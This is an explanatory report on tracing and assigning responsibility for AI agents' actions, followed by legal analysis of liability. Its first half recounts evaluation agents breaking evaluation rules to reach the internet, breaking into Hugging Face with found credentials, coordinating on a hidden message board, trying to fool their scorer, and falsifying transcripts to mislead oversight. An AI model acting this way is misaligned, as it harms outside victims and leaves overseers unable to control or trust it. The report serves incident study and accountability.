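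So late attribution mainly harmed OpenAI. If it had learned on 13 July whose agents Hugging Face was shutting out, it could have stopped the evaluations and searched for leftover keys before anyone used them.

OpenAI had also had warnings of its own before the attack:

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and internet access that the rules did not allow | The report mentions no stop |
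| 27 June | A monitoring tool reported suspicious network activity, which responders traced to an ExploitGym evaluation | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert after an outage led responders to a server that agents had taken over | Took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, fixed weaknesses; evaluations resumed on 7 July |

Detection and attribution both worked on 27 June, 12 days before the first recovered action of the later attack. Responders knew which evaluation was responsible, and $t_{\text{detect}}$ and $t_{\text{attribute}}$ from the earlier calculation were short enough. The response failed at the decision step because nobody gave the instruction to stop.

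Stopping that one run would probably not have prevented the attack, because the agents that carried it out started on 7 July or later. OpenAI would have had to keep all such evaluations paused until the agents could no longer communicate. OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise at the time that the message board existed or what it meant, although responders had seen it on 27 June. So evidence can get lost between teams as well as between companies. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

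Even after the link was made, stopping all the activity took days. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that they had used for messages. By 23 July, staff reported that all work involving the research model's family had stopped. On 29 July, OpenAI found another version still running and shut it down, so a company relying on the earlier report would have been misinformed for six days.

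### Names that the agents chose

Wijk and colleagues had much better evidence than Hugging Face. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and received about 1,300 transcripts, which record each agent's actions and reasoning, and a copy of the main message board. About 1,200 agents had used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 of those agents joined the attack.

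The agents had made up names for themselves and included them in their messages. One called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. A second agent with the same task arrived later, took a name that also began with PHASEONE, and went on to direct hundreds of other agents. The investigators first thought "PHASEONE" meant the first phase of a joint project. They did not learn that it was an agent's name until their third visit, in mid-August, about two weeks after their first.

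They were also unsure at first whether each name belonged to a single agent. With a fuller set of transcripts, they could trace almost any message to the run that wrote it, and they concluded that names were usually consistent. The names became useful only because OpenAI had separate records to check them against. An outsider with only the message board could have mistaken two agents for one, or an agent for a project.

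To test how complete their evidence was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages, but that the set contained only a little over 90% of the activity, because many transcripts had gaps. The transcripts also had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against exact times for 20 actions.

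With these records they could answer some questions that Hugging Face could not, starting with how the attack began. On 9 July PHASEONE10841 asked on the board whether anyone had credentials for Hugging Face. An agent called 38148c found some on 10 July, and early the next morning it got one of Hugging Face's servers to disclose data. That afternoon another agent, JAN183411, ran the first commands there and soon became a coordinator. An investigator with only Hugging Face's logs might mistake JAN183411 for the origin of the attack.

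Nobody had authorised the agents to touch Hugging Face. OpenAI had told them to attack one test program through one specified weakness. But the agents also took orders from each other. Investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work, directly or indirectly, from the second PHASEONE agent. That agent could not pass on authority over Hugging Face because it had none, even though these handoffs resemble a delegation chain.

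The two sides even disagree about the agents' motive. Hugging Face believes the agents wanted to steal the solutions to their test. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, think they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. Many of the tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way, and the agents hoped to fool the scorer instead. The second explanation is probably closer to the truth because it rests on more direct evidence, though a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what drove its actions.

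### Falsified transcripts

Some agents had found a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another, which is a more serious problem than gaps in the transcripts. They wanted their transcripts to look legitimate because they expected OpenAI's scorer to read them, but the scorer did not read transcripts.

Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of falsified tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%. The true share of transcripts is likely to be higher, because their automated search missed several cases they later came across, including one by PHASEONE10841 itself. The share of individual actions that were falsified is far lower, though. Every case they found was a small, obvious test, such as a command that returned "SPOOFTEST" when it should have printed "REAL".

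The preparations for a falsification also remained visible in the transcript, so an investigator could see that an agent had set one up, even if later entries were unreliable. The investigators found no sign that an agent had used the technique to hide a whole series of actions or had erased earlier entries. But they could not rule out either, since a successful falsification would be hard to find.

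The main damage to attribution is that a transcript alone no longer proves what an agent did. Suppose investigators want to know which of two agents sent a particular command to Hugging Face. One agent's transcript contains the command, and the other's contains a harmless one at the same moment. This would normally be enough to identify the sender, but if the second agent could falsify its entries, investigators also need the receiving server's log, or one that a gateway wrote and signed outside the agent's reach.

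Many more transcripts were incomplete than falsified. Most lacked some of the agent's activity, often because the agent's working environment had restarted. A missing entry, even an accidental one, can hide the responsible agent just as well as a false entry.

The message board was a partly independent but imperfect record. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied it, agents had administrator rights on the system where it was stored. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to edit or delete messages but saw none succeed, and consider later tampering unlikely.

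The amount of material created another weakness. Experts needed 27 minutes per run for Who&When. At that rate, 1,300 transcripts would take 585 hours, and these were far longer, often millions of tokens long. The investigators therefore left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack, using roughly $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. The model made errors that they did not notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change, and the model's summary did not make clear that the change was malicious. The investigators caught no deliberate lies, but they say they might not have recognised one.

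### Signatures on the message board

The agents also couldn't tell from the name on a post who had written it, because anyone could write on the board under any name. Around 07:00 UTC on 13 July, an agent reported that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted action. Another agent reasoned that the board was unauthenticated and that "names can be posted by anyone".

Some of the agents then published public keys next to their names and started signing each important message, such as an order to go ahead or to wait. By the end of the day, at least 19 agents had published keys, and the board contained 429 signed messages.

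About 1.6% of the roughly 1,200 agents published keys, and the 429 messages are less than 1% of the roughly 63,000 readable messages from the whole period. The comparison is a little unfair because signing began only on the last day. By then most of the attack was over, and the last recovered action came about seven hours later.

The scheme let an agent show that two messages came from the holder of the same key. Nothing tied the first key to a particular run, so an agent could have claimed somebody else's name first and kept it. In at least one case, an agent also appears to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

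The signatures helped investigators little. They did not find the transcript of the agent that introduced signing, even though the agent had a name, a key and a series of valid signatures. They would have needed a record from OpenAI to connect the key to a run, and the run to whoever started it.

### The Medicare portal and the UK test

Two other incidents of 2026 show that the measured delay depends heavily on which event it is counted from. An AI agent reportedly gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June, and the Australian government reportedly received word of it on 10 September. If both dates are right, the delay was 84 days, more than seven times the 11 days between the first recovered action and the link in the Hugging Face case.

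Agents misbehaved during a cybersecurity test run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. Wijk and colleagues cite the Institute's incident report when discussing agents from other companies that had also improvised message boards. The Institute reportedly contained the activity within an hour of detecting it.

The Institute's hour and the 84 days in the Medicare case have different starting points. The hour starts when somebody noticed the problem, so it excludes the time the agents had already been active. The 84 days start with the access itself. OpenAI also acted fairly quickly after detection, since the alert came on 19 July and responders were removing the agents' accounts in the first hours of 20 July. That was about 12 days after the agents first reached the internet on 8 July.

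Attribution was also easier for the Institute. It was running the test, so it presumably knew at once whose agents they were and could stop them itself, whereas the Australian government depended on somebody else to tell it.

| Case | Delay that dominated | What would have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, as the victim | Probably detection and response over a weekend | An alert that reaches a responder within minutes on any day |
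| OpenAI, as the source | Detection: 11 of the 12 days from 8 to 20 July | An alarm on any outside connection from the test, or a longer pause after the July outage |
| Medicare portal | The time until the government heard of the access | Depends on when the operator first knew |
| UK AI Security Institute | Possibly the time before detection, which the reported hour leaves out | An automatic stop at the first forbidden connection |

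The two dates in the Medicare case do not show how long the operator took to notice the access or how long it then took to report it. If the operator had known since 20 June, a rule requiring it to inform the government within three days of finding out would have meant the government heard by 23 June, 79 days earlier than it did. If the operator had found out only on 8 September, the rule would have changed nothing, and regularly searching its agents' logs for logins to outside systems would have helped much more.

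An hour is also a long time for agents as fast as those at Hugging Face. They would take about 163 actions before containment at their average rate, and about 320 at their 11 July rate. The outcome depends on what those actions can reach. If the test system blocks all outside connections on the first violation, the agents can attack only the test system during that hour.

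## Deciding who must answer for the action

By 20 July 2026 Hugging Face knew whose agents had broken into its systems, but that did not determine whether OpenAI owed it compensation, how much, or under which country's law. Even when the technical chain is complete and each party's causal share is known, legal responsibility also depends on what each party had promised, what care it owed to others, and whom the other side could reasonably rely on.

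A claimant has to find a person or company behind the AI agent to sue. The agent itself is not a legal person, so it cannot be sued and has no money of its own to pay damages.

### Authority in law and the €4,800 payment

Lawyers use "agent" for a person who acts on another's behalf. In that sense the payment agent is only a tool. Dana is the software's principal, but in law she is an agent and her company is the principal. Three doctrines in US and English law bear on her case, and most European legal systems have similar rules with somewhat different conditions.

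Actual authority covers what an agent reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has said or done. If a human clerk had paid the altered invoice in good faith, a court might well find that the clerk had actual authority, because the company wanted supplier B paid and the invoice looked genuine. Software has no beliefs for a court to examine, so the court would probably look at the limits Dana set and at how the company configured its agents. Neither included anything about account numbers.

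Apparent authority arises when the principal's own conduct leads an outsider to believe that somebody may act for it. Dana's company gave the bank a credential and agreed that the bank would carry out orders sent with it, so the bank can probably treat the €4,800 order as the company's, whatever anyone inside the company wanted. The payment agent's own claim to have permission would not be enough, because the bank's belief has to come from something the company did.

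The same rule works against the company in its dealings with supplier B. The stranger who altered the email seemed to be acting for B, but B had done nothing to create that impression. Paying the stranger therefore does not normally settle the debt, and the company still owes B €4,800.

This may change if B's carelessness helped the fraudster. In *Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford*, a US case from 2018, a buyer wired the price of 20 cars to a fraudster who had got into the seller's email. The appeals court sent the case back for a trial on which of the two was better placed to prevent the loss. If somebody had broken into B's mailbox, B's mail logs could matter as much as the records of Dana's agents.

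Ratification means approving an unauthorised act afterwards. It requires knowledge of the important facts, so the company did not ratify the payment when the orchestrator marked the invoice as paid. If the company discovers the mistaken order for 1,000 boxes of brake parts and sells the boxes anyway, it has probably ratified that order. Silence can also count as ratification if the other side reasonably takes it as consent. The company should therefore record when a responsible person learned of an error, and object quickly.

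### Contracts that no person read

The main US rules on contracts made by software are older than today's AI agents. They come from the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), a 1999 model law from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. The District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

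Under section 9, an electronic record is attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person". A claimant can prove this in any manner, for example by showing that a security procedure reliably identifies the sender. Under the official comments, a person's acts include those of an "electronic agent", which the comments describe as a tool. One example is a computer programmed to order goods when it receives certain stock information, which is almost exactly what the company's stock system does.

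Section 14 allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no individual knew about it. According to the comments, the intention needed to form a contract comes from programming and using the machine. The company could not avoid an order for 1,000 boxes just by proving that nobody had read it.

Section 10 covers errors in records sent between the parties. If both sides agreed on a procedure for catching errors and only one followed it, that side can avoid the effect of an error the procedure would have caught. For example, if the supplier had agreed to query any order more than five times the usual size but shipped 1,000 boxes without asking, the company could probably cancel, provided it had followed its own part of the procedure. Without such an agreement, the general law of mistake applies.

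A person who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent can withdraw from the transaction if the agent gave them no chance to correct the error. They must report the error promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning what they received, and not have benefited from it. This protects a customer who types 1,000 instead of 100 into a shop's ordering system, but not one whose own agent made the mistake.

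UETA determines who a record is attributed to and leaves most of the consequences to other law. It would help the brake-parts supplier prove an order, but it does not govern bank transfers, so it would not determine who bears the loss from a misdirected payment. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws assumed that an electronic agent works within preset programming. In the comments, however, it considered software that might learn from experience and devise new instructions, and left it to the courts to adapt the definition.

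### The defence that California removed

Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not assert that the system autonomously caused the harm. The rule, enacted through AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026 and stops a company from arguing that nobody should have to answer for the harm because its AI system acted on its own.

Under California's ban on the autonomous AI defense, a defendant can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or present evidence that somebody else was at fault. Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls the ban "narrow but targeted". The ban does not create a new claim, so a plaintiff still has to prove, for example, that the defendant failed to take ordinary care.

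If Dana's company sued the invoice agent's developer in California, the developer could not argue that the model had decided by itself to trust the email. It could still argue that the company never asked for an account check, that the fraudster caused the loss, or that the company was mostly at fault for running its gateway without such a check. These arguments depend on contracts, settings and logs, so AB 316 probably makes good records more valuable to defendants as well as plaintiffs.

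### Logs and human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires logs and human oversight only for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Under Article 12 of the current text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring while the system is in use.

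Article 12 gives a minimum list of fields only for certain biometric systems. Those systems must record when each use began and ended, which database was searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. Article 12 does not expressly require other systems to record a delegation chain or the authority behind an action. A log could therefore comply with it without showing that an agent acted for Dana.

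Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to notice anomalies, override or reverse its output, and halt it with a "stop" button or similar control. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. These powers are useful, but stopping the payment agent would not undo an instant transfer it had already sent.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. The new dates, set out by the Council of the EU (2026), depend on why a system is high-risk:

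| High-risk system | Logging and oversight duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI covered by EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

Dana's purchasing agents are probably not high-risk, because Annex III does not list paying suppliers. The Commission's guidelines on classification were still in draft in July 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

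The Act also does not divide losses between private parties. Hu and colleagues consider the presumption of fault in the proposed AI Liability Directive unsuited to harm that arises between components. The Commission withdrew that proposal in 2025, so claimants have to rely mainly on national law. A new Product Liability Directive will cover software put on the market after 9 December 2026. It compensates individuals for harm such as injury or damaged property, so a company that has lost €4,800 could not use it.

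### Customers who gave an agent access

Rules on unauthorised payments mostly protect consumers, and regulators wrote them with human thieves and helpers in mind. Suppose Sarah gives her household assistant her bank login to pay an electricity bill, and it spends $900 on a television.

In the US, Regulation E limits a consumer's liability for unauthorised electronic transfers. But a transfer does not count as unauthorised if the consumer gave the means of access to the person who made it, unless the consumer had already told the bank that this person no longer had permission. Sarah bears the full $900 whether a court treats the assistant like a human helper to whom she gave access or as a tool she used to make the transfer herself.

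In the EU, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the agreed form. When a customer denies having consented, the bank must prove that it authenticated the payment properly, and a record of a correct login is not necessarily enough. If the payment was unauthorised, the bank normally has to refund it by the end of the next business day. But the customer bears the whole loss if it resulted from gross negligence in protecting the login, and Sarah's bank could argue that giving her login to an assistant was grossly negligent. She would be in a much better position if the agent used a licensed payment service and did not need her password.

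| What happened | US consumer | EU consumer |
|---|---|---|
| A thief used a stolen password, and the customer reported it promptly | Bears at most $50 | Bears at most €50, unless grossly negligent |
| The customer's assistant exceeded its instructions | Probably bears everything until the bank has been told to refuse it | Depends on consent and on how carelessly the customer shared access |
| An attacker took over the assistant | Unsettled, but a stronger claim | Unsettled, but a stronger claim |

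In the last case, Sarah could argue that she never gave the attacker access. A record showing that a malicious web page triggered the purchase could then reduce her loss from $900 to $50 or less. Without that record, the bank would know only that the login was correct and that Sarah did not want the television.

Dana's company has less protection. Regulation E covers only consumers, and EU banks can agree with business customers to drop many of the usual rules. The payment agent used the agreed credential, so the €4,800 transfer was probably authorised in the legal sense even though fraud caused it. Under EU law, a bank that sends money to the account number in the order has generally carried out the order correctly. The company's best claim would be that the bank failed to make the required name check. If the bank reported a mismatch and the company's software ignored it, the company would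 probably bear the loss.

### When agents choose one another

Srinivasan, in a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, argues that most of these frameworks assume one AI system with an identifiable developer and a human who authorised its use. Suppose company X's agent receives a request and selects an agent from company Y, which then calls a third agent from company Z. No person chose this combination, and X may not know that Z was involved. If the interaction between the agents causes harm, three established doctrines become difficult to apply.

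- **Component parts.** Product liability distinguishes the maker of a part from the company that assembles the product. Here, software did the assembling while the task was running, and X's developers never specified the parts.
- **Employer's liability.** An employer answers for what employees do in their work. Srinivasan argues that this requires a principal who authorised the specific action, and that the chain of authorisation breaks between companies.
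- **Joint liability.** Several wrongdoers can be liable for the same harm, but a claimant needs evidence of what each contributed, and handoffs between agents often leave no record.

The second point is too strict, since employers can be liable for acts they never authorised, even ones they prohibited. A more basic problem with applying the doctrine here is that an AI agent is not an employee. AB 316 does not resolve the case either, because all three companies can still blame each other, even though they cannot blame the AI's autonomy.

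The main reply is that courts and contracts already divide losses among companies that never planned to work together. Sarah's contract is with X, so if X promised her a correctly booked trip, it may have to answer for any help its agent selected, much as a builder answers to a customer for subcontractors. She would not have to identify Y or Z.

X can then protect itself by letting its agent choose only agents whose operators have agreed to keep logs and share losses. The agents might agree to these terms for their companies while working, since UETA allows electronic agents to form contracts.

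Where there is no contract, joint and several liability lets the claimant collect the full loss from any one of the liable companies, which can then seek contributions from the others. If a court finds companies X, Y and Z responsible for 50%, 30% and 20% of a €10,000 loss, and Y is bankrupt, the claimant can still collect the full €10,000 from X or Z.

| Rule | The claimant receives | Who bears Y's €3,000 |
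|---|---|---|
| Each company pays only its share | €7,000 | The claimant |
| Joint and several liability | €10,000 | X and Z, divided according to local law |

This reply answers much of the legal objection but less of the practical one. A contract may limit how much can be recovered. If the developer of Dana's invoice agent charges €100 a month and limits its liability to one year's fees, the company can recover at most €1,200 of its €4,800 loss. Outsiders whose systems the agents damage may have no contract with any of the companies. Under joint liability, they don't have to prove each defendant's exact share of the harm, but they still have to prove that each defendant was responsible for some of it.

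Srinivasan also identifies missing records as the central problem, and proposes a legal duty to log every handoff, recording the agent's developer, the instructions it received and its output. Each agent would need a verifiable identity traceable to its developer. Legislators would set a rule for dividing losses, possibly a rebuttable presumption that the orchestrator's developer bears primary responsibility.

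A presumption against the developer would give victims somebody to sue straight away. But the developer may be the wrong target if it sold a general-purpose orchestrator and the operator decided which outside agents it could call. A presumption against the operator would fit that case better, and the operator is also more likely to have the logs needed to rebut it.

### The first agent-caused breach notified in Spain

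Some legal deadlines start before anyone has established who is responsible. Under Article 33 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation that controls personal data must notify the data protection authority of a breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible. It need not notify the authority if the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

On 14 September 2026 Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, announced its first notification of a breach allegedly carried out by an AI agent. The AEPD's *Primera notificación de una brecha de datos personales causada por un ataque* says that the agent searched generic files for weaknesses and logged in, and that it then found a vulnerability in the application on its own, which let it open invoices and change personal data.

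The authority stresses that this account comes from the affected organisation and still needs analysis. It has not named the organisation or the language model, and notes that the use of a particular model does not mean that the model or its provider was compromised. Similar attacks may have happened before this first notification. The AEPD (2026) received 4,494 breach notifications in the twelve months to June, and an organisation can report an agent's involvement only if it recognises it.

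Responsibility for the attack is easier to assign in principle than in the case of X, Y and Z. The AEPD describes the agent as an instrument that a third party used, and Infobae's *La Agencia Española de Protección de Datos analiza un posible ataque* (2026) reports that a person chose the target and started the tool. That person would have to answer for the attack, if they can be found. The successful login could mislead investigators because it points to the account's owner, who may be another victim. The affected organisation may also have to answer for weak security.

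It did not need to solve any of this before notifying. A notification has to describe the breach, its likely consequences, the response and, where possible, the approximate numbers of people and records affected. It does not have to name the attacker, and missing details can follow. Of the 292 new notifications that the AEPD classified in June 2026, 149 were initial reports and 143 were complete.

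Suppose supplier B discovers at 10:00 on Monday that an unknown agent has opened customers' invoices in its portal. B has until 10:00 on Thursday to notify. By then it may have only a session number and a network address, but it should report what it knows and keep looking for the operator.

The operator could know much more than B about the break-in and still have no duty under Article 33 to tell B. The article applies to organisations that control or process the affected data, and an outsider whose agent broke in normally does neither. The notification period also starts only when B becomes aware of the break-in. Such a deadline would not have helped in the Medicare case, where the delay came before the government heard of the access.

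### What each party would have to prove

The records that matter depend on who is making the claim. For the €4,800 payment and the related cases, they would include the following.

| Party | What it wants to prove | Records it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier B | The company still owes it €4,800 | Order, proof of delivery, its genuine bank details, a statement showing no payment, mail logs showing no intrusion |
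| The bank | It followed a valid order | The authenticated order, the agreed security procedure, the result of the name check and any warning it sent |
| Dana's company, against the bank | The bank should have warned it | The contract, the order as sent, the bank's full response |
| Dana's company, against the developer | The invoice agent should have checked the account | The contract and specification, the agent's version, the source of the account number |
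| The developer | The company chose to work without that check | The company's settings and instructions, warnings given, test results |
| Dana | She did what her job required | Her grant, the purchasing policy in force that day, the time she learned of the problem |
| Sarah | She had not permitted the purchase | A signed mandate or written instructions, evidence of any takeover, the time she told the bank |
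| X, against Y or Z | Another company's agent caused the loss | A record of each handoff, and the terms each operator had accepted |
| An organisation reporting a breach | It notified on time | When it became aware, what it knew then, and reasons for any delay |

The opposing side holds several of these records. Dana's company cannot read supplier B's mail logs, and X may not have access to Z's. A court can order their release, but that doesn't help if the owner has already deleted them. As soon as the company expects a dispute, it should therefore ask the others to preserve their records. Its contracts should also set a minimum retention period.

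The legal minimum for keeping logs can be too short to establish who ordered a payment. Once the AI Act's duties apply, companies using high-risk systems will have to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it. But an EU customer can have up to 13 months to report an unauthorised payment. If Sarah noticed the television on her statement after ten months, an operator that had kept its logs for only six could no longer show whether she, her assistant or an attacker had ordered it.
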